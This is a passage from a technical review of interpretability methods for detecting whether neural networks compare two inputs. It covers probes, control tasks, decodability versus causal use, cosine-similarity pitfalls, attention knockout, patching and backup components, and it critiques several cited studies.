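A lazy network can learn to recognise new "same" pairs because their statistics differ from those of "different" pairs. Add up all the coordinates of both symbols. If the symbols are identical, the sum is twice that of one symbol, and its variance is twice what two independent symbols would give. Tong and Pehlevan prove that for an infinitely wide lazy network, the test error is at most of the order of

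exp(−L/d²)

so the number of training symbols needed grows at worst with the square of the dimension. In their simulations, lazy networks often needed hundreds or thousands of symbols, and with L fixed they did worse as d increased.

One step of the proof needs a repair. The proof gives each "same" training pair a weight of 1 and, as an example, each "different" pair a weight of −1.1. But the statistical signal that identifies a new "same" pair shrinks in proportion to 1/d, so except at small d the 0.1 difference in the size of the weights outweighs it, and the network would classify the pair as "different". Making that difference shrink in proportion to 1/d as well fixes this and leaves the bound unchanged. The argument relies on squared overlaps between test and training pairs, which a probe on strictly frozen random features can also use.

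For the rich regime, Tong and Pehlevan start from a solution with four hidden units. If s(z) is the sum of a symbol's coordinates, the units together compute

f = |s(a) + s(b)| − ρ |s(a) − s(b)|

and the network answers "same" if f is positive. For identical symbols the second term is zero, so the answer is always right. For different symbols the two absolute values have the same distribution, and the answer is right with probability

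(2/π) arctan(ρ)

This is 50 per cent for ρ = 1 and 94 per cent for ρ = 10. Trained networks combine many such units, each of which uses its own direction instead of the plain sum. In the simulations, the weights for the two symbols were nearly parallel in units that favoured "same" and nearly opposite in units that favoured "different". Tong and Pehlevan prove that this arrangement is best for a simplified network with squared activations and unlimited data, and they give a heuristic argument for ReLU.

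They then approximate the rich network's accuracy on new symbols as

½ + ½ Φ(√[2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))])

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula gives 91 per cent for three training symbols and 97 per cent for five, whatever the dimension, and the simulations agree closely. It isn't a pure prediction, however. The number 13 comes from setting ρ to 1.5, near the 1.56 that Tong and Pehlevan measured, whereas their theoretical estimate was about 2.

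With only two training symbols, ρ is about 1, and the network correctly classifies all "same" pairs and half of the "different" pairs. Its accuracy is again 75 per cent, but it matches the limit for additive scores only by coincidence, since this network does compute an interaction.

The experiments with images mostly support the theory. When networks had to decide whether two patterns of black and white squares matched, richer networks needed fewer training patterns and handled larger images. The same was true for shapes made of five squares, which counted as the same if one was a rotation of the other, although even the rich networks got somewhat worse as the images grew. Two photographs from CIFAR-100 counted as the same if they belonged to the same class, and the networks were tested on classes that weren't in the training data. Richer networks generally did better, but the richest did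 worst, perhaps because it overfitted.

These results matter for probes because a nonlinear probe on two separate states is the same kind of network. Under favourable conditions, it can learn a general test of equality from about five items and apply it to new ones. A probe's success on new items therefore doesn't show that the network under study made the comparison. Real hidden states are harder to compare than independent random vectors, because they share offsets and two paraphrases never produce identical states. The form of the representation can determine whether a network extends equality to new items. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) found that an older claim that standard networks cannot do this holds only for particular kinds of representation.

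### Repeated items and unbalanced pairs

A linear probe can pass the 75 per cent mark without any interaction if the pairs are unbalanced. For example, if some items occur only in "same" pairs and the others only in "different" ones, the probe can classify every pair from one item alone. Such imbalances can be hard to notice when the relation is more complicated than equality.

*Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment* (2018) tested a classifier that received only the second word of each pair. When pairs were split at random into training and test sets, it did about as well as classifiers that received both words, except on one dataset designed to prevent memorisation of words. Scores fell when the training and test sets had no words in common. With a nonlinear classifier, the coordinate-by-coordinate product helped more in that setting.

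The choice of negative examples matters as much. *Instantiation* (2018) tested whether classifiers could match individuals with their categories, as in Marie Curie and scientist. If the wrong pairs put the category first or contained two individuals, a classifier could reject them just by telling individuals from categories. When the wrong pairs also matched an individual with a category, such as Marie Curie and lawyer, scores fell sharply, and a linear classifier failed to learn the relation properly.

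The remedy for a same-or-different task is to use every item equally often in each position and each class. One of the word datasets that Roller and Erk used comes close to this because its developers made the negative pairs by shuffling the words of the positive ones. Roller and Erk found that the linear classifier could not easily detect a clear signal in that dataset.

Holding out items guards against memorisation. *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015) used separate training and test vocabularies for this purpose, and *Relational Word Embeddings* (2019) likewise treats a split without shared words as the reliable setting. The split has to be by item, not by pair. If "dog" appears in both training and test pairs, a probe can reuse what it learned about "dog" even though every test pair is new.

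### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang introduced the best-known control for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word a fixed random label and trained the probe to predict those labels. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising words, so they subtracted its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task and called the difference selectivity. On part-of-speech tagging, linear and bilinear probes were more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy.

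A probe can compare two states without memorising anything, so selectivity doesn't measure whether it compares. A plain dot product, for example, compares the states even though it has no trained weights. A bilinear probe for pairs also compares them by construction, because it adds up weighted products of a coordinate from one state and a coordinate from the other.

Later work also questioned the measure itself. One probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.5 per cent on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot contain information about random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring how compactly the labels can be described using the hidden states,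 which also accounts for the probe's complexity.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats control tasks as a standard baseline, but many current studies shuffle the labels across examples instead, which is simpler. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), shuffling lowered accuracy on a three-way task from 0.69–0.91 to an average of 0.332 across 13 models. *To See or To Please* (2026) assigned two labels at random and obtained averages of 0.478 to 0.486 in three models.

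Such results are almost inevitable, because no probe, however powerful, can predict labels for new examples if the labels have no connection with the inputs. The control can reveal a leak between training and test data, but it can't show how much of the comparing the probe does, since even a threshold on cosine similarity would easily pass it.

More informative controls keep the suspected clue and remove everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had to rule out the possibility that its probes only inferred a state's position in the text. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffled the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. An equivalent control for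 pairs would shuffle the labels while preserving how often each item occurs in "same" pairs.

A probe may also pick up a relation visible in the text itself. *Excess Separability* therefore requires the strongest possible classifier built from surface differences, in addition to random labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a classifier on short strings of characters from the text and left entire types of scenario out of training. For paraphrases, the obvious surface baseline is the number of words two sentences share.

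None of these controls accounts for the interactions that random layers supply. To do that, the researcher has to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a simple probe used the states of a BERT model with random weights to predict the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance. The paper recommends testing findings against such networks instead of against chance. It also suggests randomising single blocks or using partly trained copies, which can show where and when a property arises.

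When same-or-different probes are used to compare a trained network with an untrained copy, both networks should process the two inputs of each pair together, and both probes should get the same number of training items. Tong and Pehlevan's results suggest that this number is worth varying. With thousands of items, a probe may be able to recognise new "same" pairs from random features alone. If five or ten items are enough in the trained network but not in the untrained copy, training has probably produced features that make the relation easier for a probe to detect.

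## When similarity or decodability and causal use come apart

Training may produce features that make a relation easy to detect but that later layers do not use. A state can also hold information that the network computed many layers earlier and never uses again.

### How a state keeps what it no longer needs

Residual connections add each layer's output to its input, so whatever an early layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. Training favors canceling it only if leaving it there increases the loss.

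Suppose that layer 4 of the earlier toy network that converges first and compares last writes its result r = |a + b| into one coordinate. Layer 5 reads r and writes z = r − 1 into another coordinate, so z is 1 for "same" pairs and −1 for "different" ones. Layers 6 to 20 don't change either coordinate, and the output depends only on z. A linear probe on r classifies every pair correctly from layer 4 to layer 20. Setting r to 0 right after layer 4 makes the network output "different" for every pair, but setting it to 0 after layer 5 doesn't affect the output.

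States also hold by-products, because computing one quantity often requires computing others first. Attention also copies more than the network needs, because it brings in a mixture of whatever the other tokens' states contain.

### Removing what a probe reads

Sharma and colleagues tested causal use in a task whose requirements they knew exactly. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head on balanced strings of brackets, such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. Each position in the string also has a depth, which is the number of open brackets (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example), and each pair of brackets has a distance, which is how far apart they are in the tree that the nesting forms. The models chose the right closing bracket at least 98 per cent of the time, even when the matching opening bracket was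 ten or more positions back.

A linear probe on the final layer's state predicted depth with a correlation of 0.67. In four harder versions of the task, the probe explained 71 to 89 per cent of the variance, but removing its direction from the state did not lower accuracy. For distance, Sharma and colleagues removed subspaces of several sizes that a probe had found in the 64-dimensional states, and compared the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same size.

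| Dimensions removed | Accuracy lost, probe's subspace | Accuracy lost, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 points | 20 points |
| 8 | 1.5 points | 49 points |
| 16 | 32 points | 63 points |
| 32 | 46 points | 75 points |

The random-subspace control shows that the output is sensitive to changes of this size, so the small effect of removing the probe's subspace isn't due to a weak intervention. Distance is a poor example of a decodable quantity, though, because its probe reached a correlation of only 0.35 and its predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average.

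The attention from a closing bracket to its partner did matter. Blocking it lowered accuracy by 97 points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points.

These results are better explained by the probes reading information left over after the model has used it than by the model never using depth or distance. The probes read the state after the last layer, when attention has already found the open bracket. In another test, Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that attention matches with each other. The share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, and they conclude that attention probably uses this information. They give no figures for removing random directions in this test, so part of the fall may be due to general damage.

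Removing a direction from the state can also fail to reveal information that the network uses. A probe on the state identified the open bracket with 100 per cent accuracy, yet removing the probe's direction did far less harm than blocking the attention connection. Sharma and colleagues infer that the model uses this information in the attention pattern and not in the state. But the model computes its prediction from the final state alone, so that state must contain whatever determines the correct bracket. With 20 types of bracket, the information probably occupies many directions, so removing one leaves the rest.

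Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, began with a probe whose direction does affect the output. They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to label each one "True" or "False" incorrectly. A probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. Removing the probe's direction from the model's state changed 18.1 per cent of the answers.

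To find out which parts of the direction were responsible, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They ranked its 16,384 features in two ways: by alignment with the probe's weights, and by how strongly a small change in the feature shifts the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. They then removed sets of 16 features:

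| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| chosen by alignment with the probe and by activity | 17.6% |
| high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| best aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| highest effect of a small change | 5.4% |
| random | 0.8% |

Removing the 16 best-aligned features changed half as many answers as removing the features high in both rankings, although it took away more of the state (13.9 per cent of its length, against 5.7) and disturbed the probe's output more. Alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is, and a rarely active feature can't have much effect, however well it aligns with the probe.

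The paper's title overstates its result. The probe's direction did influence behaviour, but the attempt to identify the responsible features from the probe's weights failed. It is also unclear whether these features represent truth. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features high in both rankings, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, so the features may just make the model more likely to answer "True". These results come from one layer of one model.

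### Accurate probes on tokens that no longer matter

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between decodability and causal use in a vision transformer that counts objects. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the classifier uses only its final state. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer model on images of one to ten black shapes until it made no errors. They then copied individual token states from one run into another and checked whether the predicted count changed.

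One image contains objects A and B, and a second contains only A. In the middle layers, copying A's state from the first run into the second changed the model's count from 1 to 2, although A was in both images. A's state must therefore have contained information about the rest of the first image, yet linear probes on the object tokens predicted the count poorly in these layers. In the final layers, the probes were over 90 per cent accurate, but copying the object tokens had no effect. For the CLS token, probe accuracy passed 90 per cent by the middle layers, but copying changed the count only in the final layers.

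This is partly due to the architecture, because no object token can affect the output after the last attention step, however accurate a probe on it is. But in an example with four objects, copying already had no effect in the last three layers, so the remaining attention steps must also have made little use of the count in the object tokens.

Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still adding information from the object tokens to CLS, which would outweigh whatever the researcher copies in. They call this account preliminary.

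Probes may have done poorly on the middle-layer object tokens simply because their task was harder. A probe had to pick the exact count from ten options, while a copied state only had to raise the prediction from 1 to 2. Copying also fell short on a harder test, where the state of an object from a three-object image raised the count in a one-object run to 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang saw the same general patterns in 20 pairs of images, all with one trained model.

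### The final answer and the next word

Just before a language model writes a word, its state must contain enough information to produce that word. A probe for the model's final answer may therefore succeed because the model is about to write the answer, not because the answer was determined earlier.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated these possibilities using synthetic puzzles where the model names several candidates before choosing one. They took the model's state just before it first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained two probes of the same kind on these states, one for the candidate the model was about to name and one for its final answer.

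| Model | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

To check whether the low final-answer scores were due to an insensitive probe, Han and colleagues added a vector for the correct candidate to each state. At a tenth of full strength, this raised the final-answer probe's score to 31.7 per cent in Qwen3.5-4B. The probe can therefore detect a weak signal in that direction, but a model might encode its answer in a different direction.

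The order reversed on multiple-choice questions, where a final-answer probe trained on Qwen3-8B's states scored 63 points above its baseline and a next-mention probe scored 23 points above its own. The model, the task, the positions and the type of probe had all changed, so the cause is unknown. An attempt to vary them separately failed because many next-mention probes did not learn their training data. Han and colleagues treat this as a failure of the probes rather than evidence that the states lack the information.

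Han and colleagues also tried to test causal use by pushing states towards another candidate, along the direction to which the probe was most sensitive. To check the method, they applied the push at the position where the model writes its answer, where an effective push should change the answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so they draw no causal conclusion from the method.

In a further, exploratory test, they replaced the whole state before one mention with the state before another. The next mention switched to the second candidate in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer hardly ever changed. They point out that the switch is nearly inevitable, because the full state before a mention has to encode the coming word.

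The same ambiguity arises when a model must output "yes" or "no" to indicate whether two sentences match. A probe trained to detect a match just before the model outputs "yes" may instead be detecting the upcoming word. Researchers could separate the match from the answer word by reversing the meaning of "yes" and "no" in half of the prompts.

### The same function with different cosines

Similarity curves have a problem that linear probes do not: two networks that compute exactly the same function can have different cosines. Suppose that the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W. Choose any invertible matrix M, replace h with Mh, and replace W with WM⁻¹. Then

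(WM⁻¹)(Mh) = Wh

and nothing after this point changes. For example, let M have the rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). It turns the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at a right angle, into (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), whose cosine is

1.8 / 1.81 = 0.994

The next layer undoes the change with M⁻¹, whose rows are roughly (5.26, −4.74) and (−4.74, 5.26). The network's output is therefore the same as before, even though the change made the two states nearly parallel.

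Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, did this in two trained networks by inserting a matrix before the final classifier and its inverse into the classifier. All predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two states changed by an average of 0.13 in a network for handwritten digits and 0.05 in one for CIFAR-10 photographs.

The nearest neighbours changed as well. Cain compared each state's ten nearest neighbours before and after, dividing the number in both lists by the number in either, and got averages of about 0.72. A ratio of 0.72 means that the two lists share about 8.4 members, so only about one neighbour in six was new, not the roughly 28 per cent that Cain concludes for the digit network.

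*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues) draws on a theory suggesting that a similarity measure should not change under transformations that leave the model's output distribution unchanged. Cosine similarity meets this condition for rotations and reflections, but generally not for other invertible matrices. If the states are multiplied by an invertible matrix M, a linear probe with weights w can use wM⁻¹ instead, so its best possible accuracy stays the same. The mixed difference of the states is also multiplied by M, so it is zero afterwards exactly when it was zero before.

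Cain's remedy is whitening, which rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions. If Σ is the matrix of average products between coordinates, the dot product of two whitened states is uᵀΣ⁻¹v, and M cancels out. But whitening also gives low-variance directions as much weight as high-variance ones. In the digit network, variances across directions ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretches the lowest-variance direction about 49 times as much as the highest-variance one.

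The change-of-basis argument is weaker for transformers. Cain notes that residual connections and normalisation may restrict the choice of the matrix M, and both do. The residual path has no weights that could undo M, so we would have to use the same M throughout, multiplying everything layers write by M and everything they read by M⁻¹. This can still change a similarity curve, but it does not let us choose the cosine separately at each layer.

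Normalisation restricts the choice further. In general, only rotations and reflections, with or without uniform rescaling, preserve the lengths that RMS normalisation divides by, and these are the same changes that preserve cosine. The exact version of the argument therefore no longer applies to the cosines of hidden states in a transformer that normalises its state before every step. It still applies inside an attention head, where multiplying every key by M and every query by the transpose of M⁻¹ leaves all the attention scores unchanged, unless the design also rotates or normalises these vectors.

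Two states can have a high cosine similarity and still affect the next layer differently. *Size Doesn't Matter*, a paper on sparse autoencoders, points out that normalisation discards a state's length before the next step uses it, which is a reason to compare states by direction. But cosine gives all coordinates equal weight, and the next layer may not. For example, the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but a layer that uses only the second coordinate gets opposite values from them.

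### Cosine between output vectors and across a layer

Two further results from 2026 show that cosine similarity can be an unreliable guide to behaviour. Neither concerns the hidden states of paired inputs, so they apply to similarity curves only by analogy.

Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, studied the vectors a model uses to score its possible outputs, such as the next tokens "dog" and "cat". As with CLIP's caption vectors, adding the same vector v to all of them shifts every score equally, so the probabilities stay the same. For any two different output vectors, one choice of v makes their cosine −1 and another makes it 1.

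In Nielsen's example, the vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a cosine of 0.8. Adding (−0.75, −0.75) to both gives (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), which point in opposite directions. Adding (−1.25, −0.25) to both instead gives (−0.25, 0.25) and (−0.75, 0.75), which point in the same direction.

Centring the output vectors removes this freedom, but a high cosine between two centred vectors still does not guarantee that their labels can tie for the highest probability. In another of Nielsen's examples, the cosine is 0.8, but a third label is always more probable wherever the two would tie. *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026) shows that the cosines between differences of output vectors determine which rankings of the labels are possible. For classifiers that decide on each label separately, the cosines between the output vectors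 themselves determine which combinations of labels are possible.

Nielsen says that the result does not extend to the states of inputs. Adding v to every final state adds a different number to each label's score, so the probabilities change. But a layer with biases could compensate by subtracting Wv from them. In such a network, adding the same offset to every hidden state can raise every cosine without affecting the output.

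Researchers who want to shrink a model often compare a token's state before and after a layer, and treat the layer as dispensable if the cosine similarity is close to 1. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that this test can fail completely. For any set of distinct labelled examples, there is a transformer that classifies all of them correctly but gets every one wrong without the layer that changes its input least. That layer makes a small change that later layers amplify, while the other layers make large changes in coordinates that don't affect the answer.

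They then removed layers from three language models and measured accuracy on ten tasks. Removing layers that changed the direction of their input more tended to reduce accuracy more, but the correlations were modest: −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Layer 16 of OLMo barely changed the direction of its input, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 66 per cent on average.

Hinostroza and colleagues also report that cosine ranked layers incorrectly in 93.8 per cent of cases. That figure overstates the problem because it includes errors of only one place among 28 layers. By their own criterion, the errors were substantial in 53.6 per cent of cases.

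A similarity curve could fail to show a comparison because the result may change the network's state only slightly. Suppose a layer compares two inputs and adds the result to the state as a vector one tenth as long as the state and at a right angle to it. The cosine similarity between the old and new states is then 0.995, but later layers could base the whole answer on the added vector.

### When a probe is a reasonable lead

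Decodability and causal use often coincide, even in the studies that stress the gap between them. The truth probe's direction did influence the answers, and the most effective set of features came from combining the probe's weights with the features' activity. In the counting model, the CLS token held a decodable count from the middle layers on and determined the prediction in the final layers. Some overlap is also to be expected because a network has limited room in its states, and training is unlikely to encode an elaborate relation between two inputs unless it helps later computation.

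Successful decoding gives a stronger reason to test for causal use when the relation is hard to decode by accident, which the researcher can check by probing an untrained copy of the network. A state that later attention steps or the readout can still access is a better candidate for that test than a token's state near the end of the network that nothing reads again. The layer where probe accuracy first jumps is a better place to start than the plateau after it, because residual connections alone can maintain a plateau.

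Deng's paraphrase probes did best at middle depth, where the later half of the layers can still use the result. This is a good reason to start an intervention in the middle layers, but not to confine it to them. In the counting model, searching only where probes were accurate would have missed the influential object tokens in the middle layers.

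## Which interventions can locate a comparison

Deng's probes give a reason to look for a comparison in the middle layers, but only an intervention can show whether the answer depends on anything there. A researcher intervenes by changing an input, a hidden state or a connection inside the network and measuring the effect on later states and on the answer. The five tests below are ordered from easiest to most demanding. Tests 1 and 2 mostly rule out explanations, and tests 3 to 5 can show that the network relies on a comparison and roughly where it happens.

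All five use a task in which the possible answers are "same" and "different". Every item occurs equally often in each position and with each answer, and the researcher keeps only pairs that the intact network gets right. Recording the margin between the two answers' scores helps, because an intervention can weaken an answer without flipping it.

### Test 1: separate runs and an untrained copy

The researcher runs every pair jointly and separately, in the trained network and in a copy with fresh random weights, and plots matched and unmatched pairs each time. Suppose that the cosines at some middle layer are these (the numbers are invented):

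| Network and run | Matched pairs | Unmatched pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, joint | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Trained, separate | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Untrained, joint | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Untrained, separate | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

When neither input can affect the other, 0.20 of the 0.25 gap remains, so that part does not require a comparison. Half of that part appears even without training. Only the other 0.05 depends on information passing between the inputs, and attention could produce it by mixing matching inputs more strongly, even if no later computation uses the match.

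A remainder of zero wouldn't rule out a comparison either, because the comparison's result may barely change the cosine. Test 1 measures how much of the curve is left to explain.

Running the inputs separately not only removes the other text but also shifts the second text to the start of the input and gives a cross-encoder one text instead of the two it was designed to take. Researchers can preserve the original positions by running the texts together and blocking all attention between them, including indirect paths through shared tokens such as separators.

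### Test 2: a different partner

The researcher keeps *a* fixed, replaces the other input, *b*, with *b'*, and measures how much *a*'s states change at each layer. If they do not change, nothing from *b* has reached them, so the states at *a*'s tokens cannot contain the result of comparing the two.

In a left-to-right model, changing the second input, b, cannot affect the activations at the tokens of the first input, a, because those tokens cannot attend to later ones. The researcher therefore also has to change a and measure the activations at b's tokens, then repeat each change and measure the activations at the position where the model writes its answer. That position can attend to both inputs, so the comparison may happen there even if neither input's tokens receive information about the other.

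The two partners should have the same number of tokens. Otherwise later tokens will shift position, and that alone will change their states. A threshold is also needed so that rounding errors are not counted as effects. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) checked its tools in two ways. Replacing a layer's activations with the same activations changed nothing, and the tools' outputs differed from those of the standard software by at most 0.00006.

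If a's states change when b is replaced with b', information from b has reached them, but the network has not necessarily compared the two inputs. In an ordinary cross-encoder, this information usually arrives at the first attention step, so the test is most useful for networks that delay the exchange. Running all four pairings of a or a' with b or b' would give the mixed difference, which measures whether the effect of changing one input depends on the other, but attention makes this nonzero in almost any joint state.

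### Test 3: blocking attention between the inputs

Researchers can test whether the answer needs the exchange by removing it. *Back to the Question* (2026) describes the usual method, attention knockout, which adds −∞ to the attention score for each chosen pair of tokens before the model turns scores into weights. The first token in each pair then receives nothing from the second through that connection, while the model's parameters and other connections stay the same.

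Blocking the exchange in layers 1 to k, and then in layers k to the last, gives two curves of accuracy. Together they say more than either does alone. Take a model with 32 layers:

| Exchange that the answer needs | Blocking layers 1 to k does harm if | Blocking layers k to 32 does harm if |
|---|---|---|
| at layer 15 | k is 15 or more | k is 15 or less |
| at layer 10 and again at layer 20 | k is 10 or more | k is 20 or less |
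| at either layer 5 or layer 25 | k is 25 or more | k is 5 or less |

If the answer depends on one exchange, both curves change at the same layer. If it depends on two, both blocks damage the answer between layers 10 and 20. If either of two routes is enough, there is a range of layers where neither block damages the answer, because blocking the early layers leaves the late route open, and vice versa. Real curves will be less clean, since an exchange can build up over many layers.

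The curves show where information moves between the two inputs' tokens, which isn't always where the network compares them. A network could copy b's features into a's tokens at layer 15, then compare them with a's features at layer 20 by processing each token separately.

Blocking only the direct connections between a and b also leaves two other routes open. Information can pass through a third token, such as a separator, and in a language model the answer position can read both inputs directly. Cutting that position off from a does not help, because the model then loses a altogether and would fail any question about it. Researchers can check whether a block has done this kind of damage by asking a control question that needs only one input, such as which city the first sentence mentions.

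Khan and colleagues used good controls, although they studied a shortcut rather than a comparison of two inputs. Their model, Laya, chooses among options that each have a name and a description. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, one version of the model followed the name in 66.9 per cent of 320 questions. The model computes each option's score from a marker token. Blocking attention from the marker to the option's own name, in layers 14 to 17 of 28, cut that figure to 16.2 per cent, while accuracy with the original names stayed at 90 per cent. Blocking the marker's attention to the question, the other options or the text had no effect, so the drop was not a general effect of blocking attention.

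Although the other options had no effect, Laya may still compare options, because the block did not cover the two layers after the encoder, which mix all the tokens. Khan and colleagues wrongly predicted that the model would read the names in the first third of the network, which is a good reason to sweep every layer instead of testing only a likely one.

### Unfamiliar states

Blocking attention produces states that the network may never have processed before. If a token normally gives 60 per cent of its attention to b, blocking b multiplies all its remaining weights by 2.5. This distortion could reduce accuracy even if the token took nothing useful from b. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) says that knockout is "not ecological" for this sort of reason, can miss diffuse flows, and does not reveal what information passes through a connection.

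A related problem is that patching, which replaces a state or part of one with its value from another run, can produce states the network would not reach naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc, although both original states were natural. The paper also reports measurable departures from natural states with three common kinds of intervention in real models.

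Such a departure is harmless if it does not affect the following layers. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive in normal runs, especially when that pathway produces the answer the researcher predicted. Copying a token's whole state reduces this risk but does not remove it. The copied state is itself natural, but neighbouring states may still contain traces of the replaced input.

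*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, automatically checks how far a patched activation is from normal ones. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average normal activation after rescaling each direction by its usual spread. By default, it flags distances above 2, and it treats a flagged patch as potentially misleading if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the runs.

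Researchers should set that threshold from their own data, by comparing patched states with held-out ordinary ones. In d dimensions, the squared distance of an ordinary Gaussian state averages d, so with 4,096 dimensions a typical distance is about 64. If the library applies its formula as written, a threshold of 2 would flag practically every ordinary state.

### Backup routes and counterweights

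Accuracy can also hold up after a block because other parts of the network take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-known case in GPT-2 small. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should write "Mary", and three attention heads help it do so. Removing them lowers the margin between the right and the wrong name, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

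To fix this, they test every other component twice, once with the main heads in place and once with them removed, and look for components whose effect grows. Ranking heads by this growth identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the growth depends on which heads are missing.

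Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that ablation activates dormant components. They argue that some later components always oppose the main signal in proportion to its strength. Suppose the main component adds 3 to the margin, an opposing component subtracts 2, and everything else adds 1, for a total of 2. Removing the main component also removes the opposition, so the margin falls to 1. The loss is 1 instead of 3, even though no component has taken on a new role.

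Weakening the main signal in steps can distinguish a backup that switches on after a failure, which should produce a bend, from a counterweight, which should produce a straight line. In a test on four language models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 downstream directions responded to the signal's strength. Straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at intermediate ones with a median error of 9 per cent of each direction's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also behaved as counterweights. These results are good evidence against a general switch, though a line through a few strengths could miss a small bend, and the other three heads did not behave as counterweights.

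On either account, an exchange can be important even if the loss in test 3 is small. Blocking several routes together and blocking them to different degrees are therefore both worth trying. For example, subtracting log 2 from an attention score partly blocks a route by halving that token's weight before the model rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Routes can compete as well as compensate. Khan and colleagues trained another version of Laya with randomised names, and it followed a misplaced name in only about 11 per cent of questions. When they blocked its access to the descriptions, this rose to 56 to 58 per cent. The route from the names was still there, but the route from the descriptions had been overriding it.

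### Retraining under a mask

Some researchers block attention and then retrain the network. Retraining lets the network adapt, so it no longer faces unfamiliar states, but this changes what the result means. *MICE* reports a ranking experiment of this kind, in which a cross-encoder was fine-tuned separately for each mask. In MiniLM, a small model, one mask kept query and document apart for the first 4 of 12 layers, then let information flow only from document to query. This lowered the average ranking score from 63.8 to 62.6 out of 100. In Ettin-32M, keeping them apart for the first 6 of 10 layers lowered the score from 61.0 to 59.9. These scores come from the kind of data the models were trained on, and Ettin lost more on unfamiliar data.

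The experiment shows that a model can learn to rank well without early exchange, but not that the original model made no use of it. MiniLM scored 63.0 when no information could pass from query to document at any layer, and 63.0 under an older scheme that blocks the opposite direction. If these scores measured what an ordinary cross-encoder uses, neither direction would matter much. But the earlier cross-encoder studies that *MICE* cites found that the flow from document to query, which the older scheme blocks, matters most. A retrained model can presumably compare the inputs in whichever tokens still receive both.

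### Test 4: exchanging one input's features

Test 4 changes activations and leaves the connections intact. The researcher runs a base pair and a source pair, copies b's activations after layer k from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. Repeating this for every k shows how deep into the network the answer still depends on the activations at b's tokens.

In the toy network that converges first and compares last, let the base pair be a = +1 and b = −1, for which the answer is "different", and take b's state from a run with b = +1:

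| b's state replaced after | b's state on entering layer 4 | Result of layer 4 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer 0, 1, 2 or 3 | (1, 3) | 2 | "same" |
| layer 4 | (−1, 3) | 0 | "different" |

The exchange flips the answer when made at any layer up to layer 3 and has no effect afterwards, because layer 4 reads b and no later layer does. The similarity curve did not show this, since the cosine had been rising since layer 1 while b's features remained just as important.

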